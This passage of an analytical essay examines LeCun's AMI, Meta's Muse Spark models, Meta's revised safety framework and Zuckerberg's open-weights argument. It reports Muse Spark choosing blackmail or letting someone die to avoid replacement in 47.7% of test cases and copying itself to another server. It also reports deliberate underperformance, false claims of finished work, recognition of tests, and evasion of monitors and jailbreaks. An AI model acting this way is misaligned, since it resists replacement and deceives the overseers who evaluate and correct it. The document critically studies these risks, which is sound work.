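JEPA may even make the guardrail less effective in one respect. The guardrail scores the encoder's summary, so it cannot penalise anything the encoder has dropped. AMI's website promises models capable of "ignoring unpredictable details" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and people are among the least predictable things in a warehouse. If the delivery cart's encoder has learned from thousands of hours of video in which workers stand or walk, a worker kneeling behind a pallet might get nearly the same summary as the pallet alone. The predicted guardrail cost of the direct aisle would then be zero, so increasing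 the guardrail's weight would not make the cart take the detour.

Engineers can presumably reduce this risk by training the encoder to keep the information the guardrails use, or by giving the guardrails their own sensors. Both remedies require engineers to know in advance which details matter for safety, but the design was attractive largely because they would not have to foresee every situation.

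### How open AMI is

AMI plans to publish academic papers and to open-source some of its technology, according to a TechCrunch report that SiliconANGLE cites. LeCun told Wired that the first models would come "quickly". In *AMI Labs*, the research firm Sacra expects customers to use the models either through AMI's servers or by running their own copies, which it says could be open source.

"Some of its technology" resembles the "mix of open and closed models" that Meta announced in July 2025. AMI's investors have paid for a company whose main product will be its models, so LeCun now has the commercial problem that Zuckerberg said Meta did not have. A world model tuned for one manufacturer's engines may be worth little to anyone else, so AMI might be able to publish a general model and charge for adapting it, though it has not said that it will.

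AMI has said very little about its products. In September 2026 Rabbat told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Even some suppliers and partners of world-model companies do not know exactly what they are building, and Begeek's *World models* (2026) interprets the silence as a deliberate way to hold off competitors. A company can keep its product plans secret and still publish its research, as Meta did when FAIR published freely. But LeCun's old condition, that a lab's results be public, is harder to meet in a company that has only its research to sell.

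The choice of Paris fits better with LeCun's older worry about a few American and Chinese firms controlling everyone's culture. An independent company in France would add a competitor, but it would spread power less widely than published weights do, because AMI would still decide who gets the models.

### What he has said since

LeCun has not changed his view on extinction, but his language has become harsher. In May 2026 he called such fears "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high-school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He advised people to ignore the chief executives of the leading laboratories. By October he was calling Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much AI safety work, "super toxic". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin,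 2026) also reports his view that the movement's followers inside the laboratories make bad decisions out of "paranoia". He may be right about how the warnings affect teenagers and about why some people give them, but neither point is evidence about whether the warnings are true.

Forlini reports that LeCun called the recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, and had named this lack as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. The two drew opposite conclusions. LeCun's thesis is that people *can* build controllable AI, and a preventable accident does not refute it. But his explanation of the incidents somewhat weakens his case for open release, because someone who thinks the best-funded laboratories in the world cannot secure a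 sandbox should expect even less of the thousands of strangers who download a model's weights.

The rest of his position is much as it was at Meta, apart from the exception he now makes for mathematics and software. The phrase "controllable and safe", which he used in his talks at Meta, now appears on AMI's website. He attacked the blocking of AI models in June 2026, after Meta had released a closed flagship model.

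### A test that nobody has run

To test the controllability thesis directly, researchers would need a machine that plans with a learned world model under guardrail objectives, and tasks it could finish faster by violating those objectives. They would test the machine in situations its training did not cover and count how often it entered a forbidden state. Then they would give the same tasks to a language-model agent fine-tuned to follow the same rules. If LeCun is right, his design should break the rules far less often while completing at least as many tasks.

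A good result with a weak planner would not be enough, because a stronger planner examines more plans and so has more chances to find a mistake in its own guardrail. Suppose the system wrongly scores 1% of forbidden plans as harmless. If it considers n forbidden plans that are quicker than any permitted one, the chance that at least one of them slips through is

1 − 0.99^n

That is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000. Like LeCun's formula about tokens, this calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors may cluster in a few places that engineers can find and fix, and a cautious planner could avoid plans for which its world model's predictions are uncertain. It would take an experiment to find out whether violations become more or less common as the planner improves.

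The test would also need many trials. If a machine breaks no rules in 1,000 attempts, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A machine making 10,000 such decisions a day could then break its rules up to 30 times a day. The researchers would also have to change the machine's goal or switch it off during jobs that never finish, because LeCun's answer about the robot and the coffee is weakest for such jobs.

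AMI has reported no test of this kind. LeCun told Heikkilä in December 2025 that "baby" versions of his new systems would appear within 12 months and larger ones within a few years, but he allowed that there might be an unforeseen obstacle. The first results may well come from industry. Running a jet engine for a year without overheating it would be an achievement, but the forbidden states are temperatures and pressures that sensors can measure, and control engineers have kept machines within such limits for decades. Success there would be little evidence that a machine that deals with people can be controlled, because somebody would first have to write a guardrail against deceiving them.

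## The closed Muse Spark model and the revised framework of April 2026

After LeCun left Meta to build an alternative to language models, the company's next flagship was another language model, Muse Spark. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, released on 8 April 2026, and this time Meta kept the weights private. The day before the release, Meta had adopted the second version of its policy on dangerous models, which it renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

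### A flagship with nothing to download

People could use Muse Spark through the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to put it into WhatsApp, Instagram and its smart glasses within weeks. Meta also offered "select users" a private preview of an API (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's closed rivals. In July, Meta opened its API to developers with an improved version called Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg said the aim was to deliver strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026).

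Meta gave no reason in the launch post for keeping the weights private, but it suggested that the arrangement might be temporary. Kahn reports that the company hoped to open-source future versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a post by Zuckerberg saying that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Neither statement included a date or a condition, and Meta could keep Zuckerberg's promise by releasing the weights of a less capable model.

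Of the reasons Zuckerberg gave investors in July 2025 for keeping some models closed, size applies least to Muse Spark. Meta called the model "small and fast by design" and said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. His concern about helping competitors applies better, because rivals had more to gain from Muse Spark than from Llama 4. Muse Spark scored 89.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it beat all three on a difficult health test.

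The remaining reason for keeping the model closed was safety. Meta may well have believed that an open release would be too dangerous, but its published tests could not have shown this. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains that Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights", meaning a closed release.

### What Meta changed in the framework

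The second version ends with a change log. These are the main changes:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate risk | Release | Deploy |
| Main standard | Uniquely enable | Substantially contribute |
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
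| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's own models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, those that match a model Meta has already found dangerous, and any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Publication | No duty to publish ratings | A report for each frontier release |

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is a smaller retreat than it looks, largely because Meta now assigns the rating at a different stage. Under the old framework, a high rating blocked release until safeguards brought the risk down to moderate. Meta now rates the model without safeguards, then requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment. The condition for release is much the same, but Meta no longer withholds a model with a high rating by default.

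The change to the critical rating is more substantial. Meta could already avoid having to "stop" development by finding another obstacle in the attacker's way and rating the model again. Now it may continue development as long as catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the document, Meta equates this with moderate or lower risk, which is stricter than the phrase suggests. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, it doesn't apply this qualification to high-risk models, which are less dangerous.

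The new standard is easier to meet, because a model can substantially contribute to a scenario by being "a material factor" in it, even if it isn't essential. The change log slightly misdescribes the old rules. In 2025, only the critical rating required unique enablement, while the high rating required significant uplift. A model can still be rated critical for unique enablement, but it can now also be rated critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if nobody outside Meta ever uses it.

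The policy became wider in scope and more permissive in outcome, and the two changes probably depend on each other. The lower threshold covers more models, and Muse Spark was one of the first. If a high rating without safeguards had meant a flat ban, Meta could not have put its new flagship into its own app. A company that intends to keep releasing models can accept a low threshold only if crossing it does not automatically stop the launch. This can be good for the public, because a rule that requires safeguards on many models may prevent more harm than a ban that never applies to any.

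Under the revised framework, nearly everything depends on whether the safeguards work and on who decides that they do. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, runs the lab that builds the models. He and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the rating, and he approves deployment. Employees can report violations anonymously, but their reports go to these two people as well as to Meta's internal governance staff. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". This is true of its coverage and of what Meta must publish, but the old version had firmer rules on when to stop.

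### The same novices under the new rules

In the hypothetical example from the discussion of the 2025 framework, a model raised novices' success at a laboratory protocol from 10% to 40%, and Meta's managers treated any uplift above 15 percentage points as significant. Meta has not put a number on "a material factor" either, so suppose the managers keep the 15-point limit. The model's 30-point uplift would then make it high-risk before safeguards, whether Meta plans an open or a closed release.

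Meta then assumes a different attacker for each case. For a closed release, the safeguards must withstand someone who can only send the model prompts, using the best known jailbreaks. For an open release, they must also withstand someone who can continue the model's training. Meta must train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Suppose this training raises the novices' success to 45%.

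| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 10% | 10% |
| Success with the model, no safeguards | 40% | 45% |
| Success against the safeguards | 13% | 45% |
| Remaining uplift | 3 points | 35 points |
| Decision | Deploy | Do not publish the weights |

Refusals and filters stop most of the novices when the model is closed, but if the weights are open, an attacker leaves out the filter and trains the refusals away, so neither safeguard works. Meta could still publish the model if it found a safeguard that survives retraining, such as removing the dangerous material from the training data. If novices then succeeded only 18% of the time even after an attacker's best efforts, the uplift would be 8 points and Meta could release the weights. It would have to update the model's public report when it moved from a closed release to an open one.

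This is a real improvement on Meta's assessment of Code World Model, which left out fine-tuning.

The standard for closed models is less demanding than it first appears. As an illustration, Meta cites BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack it with jailbreaks. An attack could therefore succeed 60% of the time and the model would still pass. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get through with probability

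1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

Meta says it may raise the threshold for more capable models, and it monitors accounts for people who persist. Much of the protection for a closed model therefore comes from watching users, which Meta cannot do when people run a model on their own computers.

### Loss of control as a loss of sight

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and have no realistic way to regain that power. The revised framework adds a procedure for dealing with a model that lies to its developers, a case Patel had raised with Zuckerberg in 2024.

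For weapons and hacking, Meta starts from a catastrophe and works backwards. With uncontrolled AI, it thinks many of the catastrophes that might occur are impossible to foresee, so instead of listing them, it asks which of its current means of control would have to fail first. It assumes that a system that has stopped performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm. It settled on two outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

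Testing has two stages. A model that passes any of the first checks goes on to harder tests.

| Outcome | First check: can the model... | Harder test: can the model... |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of evaluation | consistently complete software tasks, without help, that take a professional two or more hours? | do the research of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, or greatly speed up AI progress? |
| Loss of evaluation | do worse on chosen tests while scoring normally on others, when testers set it up to do so? | recognise tests and adapt to them without monitors noticing? |
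| Loss of monitoring | carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task, and still do the main task well? | identify the monitor, then evade or disable it undetected? |

A model that passes none of the first checks gets a moderate or lower rating and needs no specific safeguards. If a model does well on the harder tests, Meta does further threat modelling and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before choosing between a high and a critical rating. For the harder tests of evasion, Meta also counts a model as capable if the company cannot rule out the ability with reasonable confidence. This is the right approach, because a model that evades monitors well would leave little evidence of it.

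The two-hour check matters because if AI does the work of AI researchers, new abilities may appear faster than Meta can test for them. The separate worry about tests is that a model could behave well because it detects the test, then behave differently in use.

The definition concerns people's power to act on a system, but the outcomes concern evaluation and monitoring, which only show when people need to act. A company could see that a model was misbehaving and still be unable to stop it. Meta discusses models that copy their own weights to other computers or acquire money and computing power, and people who gradually cede so much to AI that they can no longer intervene. But it classes these as emerging risks, which need more research before they can affect a rating.

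Like the first version, the new rules leave LeCun's controllability thesis untouched, since Meta was applying them to a language model.

### The ratings

| | Muse Spark, before safeguards | Muse Spark 1.1, before safeguards | Both, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
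| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, 55.7% on human pathogens and 54.4% on molecular biology. These scores were far above those of Code World Model, which had been about level with human experts. Meta also tested models on the steps where real attackers tend to get stuck. An unnamed open model scored 56.3% on biological threats, compared with 50.0% for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92% on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats.

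Under the 2025 framework, Meta might have used that open model to argue that Muse Spark added little. Meta gave Muse Spark a high rating anyway, which suggests that the "substantially contribute" wording has made comparisons with rival models less important. The revised framework still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have "existing AI models", while its new cyber scenarios compare costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A future model could therefore look dangerous by one baseline and harmless by the other.

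With its safeguards on, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, against 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On other subjects, it was easier to jailbreak than either of them. Meta's strongest series of attacks got it to produce disallowed material for 44.6% of requests, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4.

The cyber rating changed within three months. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the professional hacking puzzles in Cybench, a standard set, but completed none of ten realistic attacks that required moving through several machines. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the newer model a score of 92.9% on the puzzles but a success rate of only 0.5% across attempts at the realistic attacks, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating and added safeguards for the API.

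Muse Spark appears to have passed one of the framework's three initial checks for loss of control. It completed 42.9% of a set of software tasks that take people more than an hour, below the 50% that Meta looks for, and those tasks are shorter than the two hours the framework specifies. It also failed the check on side tasks, because adding a hidden task cut its success at the main one from 81.7% to 49.2%. But when Meta told it to do badly on chemical and biological questions and normally on everything else, its scores on the dangerous subjects fell by 32 points and its general knowledge score by less than half a point, which seems to meet the framework's second check. Meta then tested whether the model could hide what it was doing, and a simple monitor that read its written reasoning caught it more than 90% of the time, with fewer than 5% false alarms.

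In a test called Agentic Misalignment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company that plans to replace it or has goals that conflict with its own. It can prevent the replacement or protect its goals only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive or letting someone die. Muse Spark did something harmful in 47.7% of the 234 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly more often than Muse Spark. In the framework, Meta gives "at most 50%" as an example of an acceptable score. The limit applies only to models that have reached certain capabilities, so Muse Spark may not have needed to meet it. Still, it is strange to call a rate of almost half acceptable when two of Muse Spark's three main rivals scored zero.

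Meta argues in its defence that the scenarios are artificial and that Muse Spark did not work as an autonomous agent in the Meta AI app. The second argument stopped applying in July, when developers became able to build agents on Muse Spark 1.1. By then the score had fallen to 1.1%.

### A model that notices its tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before launch. Its *Scheming research* reports "the highest rate of evaluation awareness we have observed to date". The model often described a scenario as an "alignment trap", sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

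Apollo's summary gives no percentage, but Meta also measured this tendency. In the body of its report, Meta says that the model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal ones. The report's summary gives the figures as 19.8% and 2.0%. The large gap may exist because the model read about the public tests during training, or because Meta's internal tests are more realistic.

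Suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. Meta found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, and in all three the model behaved better when it voiced suspicion. One of them asks questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Muse Spark correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time when it did not. Since it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of these cases, the effect on its overall score is small:

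0.085 × (82 − 57) ≈ 2 points

Even this may not be cause and effect, because the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest to get right. But the calculation covers only cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test. If it recognised other tests without saying so, the true effect could be much larger, and Meta acknowledges that its method would not detect this.

Apollo's other results are also hard to interpret. Without strong prompting, Muse Spark misled people or concealed information in 8% of cases on average, rising to 30% on impossible programming tasks, where it falsely claimed to have finished. When Apollo gave the model a goal to pursue at all costs and let it discover that the company planned to replace it, the model often copied itself to another server. These scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it would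 happen in ordinary use. The honest answers are suspect too, because the model often explained its honesty by saying that it was in a test.

Meta decided that the finding was "not a blocking concern for release". That is reasonable for chemical and biological risk, because the model voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of cases on any of those tests, and its scores matched what one would expect from its general ability. The one worrying sign was that its scores on the dangerous subjects fell by about 3.6 points when Meta told it that too much biological knowledge would get it shut down, even though nobody had told it to hold back. The drop was significant on two of the six sets of questions.

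The reasoning is weaker for loss of control. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether a task was a safety test, it identified 33% of the chemical and biological tests and 66% of the loss-of-control tests. The loss-of-control rating depends most on the model behaving the same way when it knows it is being tested, yet it comes from the tests the model can recognise most easily.

Muse Spark 1.1's better score on Agentic Misalignment has the same problem. The test is public, and over the same three months the model's success rate on tasks that require it to work out the limits of its own environment rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Meta may have trained out the bad behaviour, or the model may have learned what testers look for. Apollo raised this question about frontier models in general in July, reporting that visible misbehaviour was declining while the training methods used for commercial models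 made them more inclined to seek reward.

### Whether closing the weights helps with control

Meta writes that attacks with weapons or hacking tools are more likely to come through people's use of a deployed model, whereas loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". If that is right, keeping weights private mainly protects against misuse, because a model can deceive its developers before they release it.

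Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) that its researchers are using the new model to automate parts of model development and evaluation. An AI that helps build and test its successors has opportunities to cause trouble no matter who else can download it. In August 2026, a model undergoing outside testing reached another company's systems, which keeping its weights private would not have prevented.

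But Meta's claim of similar probability is hard to reconcile with its own definition, which includes the ability to modify a system and shut it down. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it can't modify or shut down other people's copies. The owners of those copies still can, so an open release is not in itself a loss of control. When a fault appears in all the copies at once, though, thousands of owners have to notice it, believe the warning and act, and some of them will prefer the faulty version.

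In July, Meta replaced the Muse Spark model behind its app, which chose harm in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment cases, with one that did so in 1.1%. If Meta had published the first model's weights in April, anyone could still be running it with whatever tools they chose.

Monitoring also depends on who runs the model. Meta gave Muse Spark a hidden side task alongside its main task in 26 simulated work settings. Without a monitor, the model completed both tasks 36.2% of the time. That fell to 8.8% when an automated monitor watched its actions and answers, and to below 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning. Meta can require such a monitor on its own servers, but the owner of a downloaded copy can leave it out, perhaps only to save money. The two outcomes in Meta's framework are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it. The first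 is therefore about equally likely whether the release is open or closed, but an open release gives up Meta's ability to monitor the copies from the first day.

One advantage of open weights for control is that outsiders could better investigate whether Muse Spark knows when it is being tested. They could read everything the model writes before it answers and examine its internal workings for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Meta says it cannot settle this question from behaviour alone. It could not compare Muse Spark's awareness of tests with that of its closed rivals because it had no access to their full reasoning, and outsiders now have the same difficulty with Muse Spark. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness brings this kind of scrutiny.

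On balance, keeping weights private does little to prevent a loss of control, but it improves the chance of ending one. That would be a reason to keep a model closed if its developer seriously expected to have to shut it down. Meta's published assessment of Muse Spark gives no sign that Meta expected this. Meta rated the risk of losing control as moderate or lower, even without safeguards. Its high rating was for chemical and biological weapons, where the danger comes from the people who would use the model.

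## The return to open weights from August to October 2026

Four months after launching Muse Spark as a closed model, Meta began publishing weights again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the best model it offered. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that the way to stay safe from superintelligence is to give it to everybody. Meta released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights in October, three days after launching a stronger model whose weights it did not release.

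### What Meta opened and what it kept

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | 10 August | Public, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Private; Meta undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Private |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | 15 October | Public, under Meta's own licence |

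*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Glimmer's licence as "permissive". The licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard software licence with none of the limits on large companies or particular uses that the Open Source Initiative had objected to in Llama. *Optime 30B*, by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card, which describes Glimmer as distilled from Muse Spark and built to carry out tasks on its own.

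Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. The model it released in October has no version number in its name (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Some observers suspected that Meta had taken 1.3 and damaged it with safety training. Lambert (2026) argues in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the model is much more likely to be 1.2, since it would then have lost only one point on a widely used index of model capability. The file name of the picture on Meta's announcement also includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

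If Lambert is right, Meta kept its promise, but the promise had lost some of its value. In August, Meta promised to release the weights of its best available model. By the time it released them, it had brought out three better models.

The gap between Meta's open and closed models was large. Lambert puts Muse Spark Open well ahead of any other American open model but behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. He ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Wang had said that even Spark 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model. If Wang was right, Meta's cutoff for publishing was close to the level of the best open models in the world. One would expect this if Meta judged the danger or commercial cost of each release by what people can already download.

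Size, one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave investors in 2025 for keeping models private, now counts for much less. Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, yet Meta runs it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter the weights would need 1,632 gigabytes, so this version must use about one byte or less. For each token the model uses only 42 billion parameters, or 42 gigabytes at one byte each, and the computers read memory at 1,200 gigabytes per second. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about

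1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read. A small firm or a criminal group can now run such a model on a machine that fits under a desk, with no provider monitoring what it does.

The licence is stricter than Llama's in one way. Lambert says a company making more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in products. This limit affects many ordinary companies, whereas Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large ones. Lambert thinks developers set such limits to get a share of the revenue from firms that resell access. The licence allows internal research and applications, but products must display "Built with Muse" and users must accept a policy on permitted uses.

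These terms also cover the model's outputs, so Lambert finds it unclear whether anyone can safely use those outputs to train another model. Zuckerberg had defended training on other models' outputs in his essay two months earlier, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### Refusals that the owner can remove

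Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says this makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". A downloaded copy comes without Meta's filters and monitors, so safety depends more on the model's own refusals. The extra training should help when a business builds a chatbot without a filter, but much less against someone who retrains the model, which Meta's announcement encourages developers to do.

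Meta also says that the model met the thresholds for release under its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If the thresholds have not changed since April, this is a strong claim. Meta had rated both earlier Muse Spark models high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and the April thresholds required the safeguards on an open release to withstand retraining.

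Refusals alone could hardly have done it. Meta might have kept dangerous material out of the training data, or it might have found that the model gives attackers little that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't already give them. Only the first would mean that the model is hard to misuse. In the announcement, Meta specifies neither explanation, refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The report should have come before the open release, because Meta cannot take the weights back if outside experts find a mistake in it.

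### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Meta sells access to Muse Wonder through its API and its programming service, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers can use the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). On launch day, Meta would not say whether it would release either model openly, Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Wang told Fried, "We're still committed to open source," and pointed to Glimmer.

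Wang gave more detail soon afterwards. He said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). This is more specific than the "mix of open and closed models" of 2025, because it indicates that the most advanced models will usually be closed.

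"Security" is consistent with a concern about misuse. Fried reports that Meta had strengthened Wonder's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and any filters or monitoring on Meta's servers would not apply to copies of the model run elsewhere. "Performance" is harder to interpret, because a model does not get worse when other people can download it. Wang may have meant Meta's lead over its competitors, or that its strongest models run well only on its own hardware. As Kitson reports them, neither of his reasons concerns Meta losing control of the model.

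European law gives Meta little incentive to open its best models. Constantin explains that the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk, as a frontier model likely would.

### An argument from the balance of power

In his 2025 letter on superintelligence, Zuckerberg did not mention loss of control. In the August essay he does, and offers an answer. It rests on five premises:

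1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can be good for everyone.
2. If everyone has an agent that serves their own goals, the agents will check one another.
3. Those who defend society will keep ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power.
4. Billions of people will adopt these agents only if the agents are aligned with them, so mass adoption will mean that alignment is solved.
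5. People must direct the large majority of AI computing power, leaving a smaller part for systems that improve themselves.

The first premise is true of many questions. Zuckerberg's example is a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. He is right that a company should not settle such matters for everybody. But alignment researchers often ask a more basic question, whether a system does what its developers intend and lets them correct it. Parents who disagree about testing can still agree that they don't want an AI that deceives the people running it. Zuckerberg also keeps some central rules. He says agents need "important legal and safety boundaries", and somebody at Meta has to decide what these are.

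Zuckerberg supports the second premise with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. This is plausible, but it depends on a judge whom both sides obey, and the agents in his wider society have no such judge. It also depends on the lawyers being about equally good. Elsewhere in the essay, he proposes free agents for everyone and an auction for extra computing power, so a landlord's lawyer might think about a case a hundred times longer than the tenant's.

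Agents can check one another only if they do not all fail in the same way. Suppose three agents each have a 10% chance of missing a fraud. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three run on the same model and share its blind spot, the chance is still 10%. Zuckerberg says the balance would be "further enhanced" by several labs whose models have different values, but that variety is closer to a necessity for catching a fault in the models themselves. Even rivals that hold each other back may do little to make anyone else safer.

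Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), republished from Tencent Tech, raises a different objection. Personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure, which favours large companies, so Zuckerberg's plan might produce a more concentrated platform than the one he warns against. Zuckerberg's answer is that Meta will offer free versions and a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see people's information, and that other labs and cloud companies will also supply computing power. The private mode would limit what Meta knows about people, but Meta could still change the agent, raise its price or switch it off. Open weights would prevent this for anyone able to run them, but Meta's strongest agents run on models whose weights it does not release.

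### More computing power for the defenders

Zuckerberg repeats his 2024 argument that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and adds that they will sometimes have better models too. He points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models while dealing with its recent security incident. The incident is a good example of defenders needing models they can run themselves, but it doesn't show that they need the strongest ones to be open.

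Having more computing power helps, but defenders have to find nearly every hole while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 security holes, and the defenders find and repair 95. An attacker with much less computing power has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five. The chance that he finds at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the defenders repair 99, it falls to 20%. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave the attacker nothing to find. Until then, he proposes that laboratories share unfinished versions of new models with the government, so that engineers can repair critical systems early. This is a sensible idea, and by proposing it he concedes that defenders need a head start as well as more computers.

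He is less sure about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge. Tighter control of materials would help whether or not any model is open. But he also says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company could do that with a closed model, but an openly released model that had helped cause an attack would remain available for others.

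### What billions of users would notice

Zuckerberg's fourth premise is that people will not hand their private affairs to agents they cannot trust. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This follows if adoption requires alignment, but adoption requires only that people trust the agent, or at least find it useful enough to put up with. Meta can also offer an agent to billions of people by adding it to apps they already have.

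Mass use does reveal some failures that no laboratory would find. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every ten million days of use. A test lasting a thousand days would almost certainly miss it. With three billion users, it would happen about 300 times a day:

3,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 300

Zuckerberg could fairly reply that this is far better scrutiny than any company's tests provide. But an individual user would encounter the failure about once in 27,000 years, so nearly everyone would go on trusting the agent. Someone would have to collect the reports and notice the pattern, and the private mode would make that harder because Meta could not see those conversations.

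The calculation also depends on users being able to recognise a failure. If an agent quietly steers people towards worse insurance, few of them will compare the policies. An agent that behaves well because it expects people to be watching would give even less warning, and Apollo Research had found Muse Spark unusually quick to recognise tests. Such an agent might behave well for billions of users until circumstances changed for all of them at once, in which case adoption would have made the failure larger but no easier to foresee.

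Aligning AI with individuals also doesn't prevent misuse. If a poisoner's agent shares his goals, it is aligned in Zuckerberg's sense, and only the central safety boundaries could stop it from helping him. If he has downloaded the model, he can try to remove those boundaries with further training.

### A system that outruns the others

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest problem for the essay. In 2025 he presented self-improving AI as good news. He now writes that any laboratory that does not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind. He says such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He proposes that people should direct "the significant majority" of the computing power.

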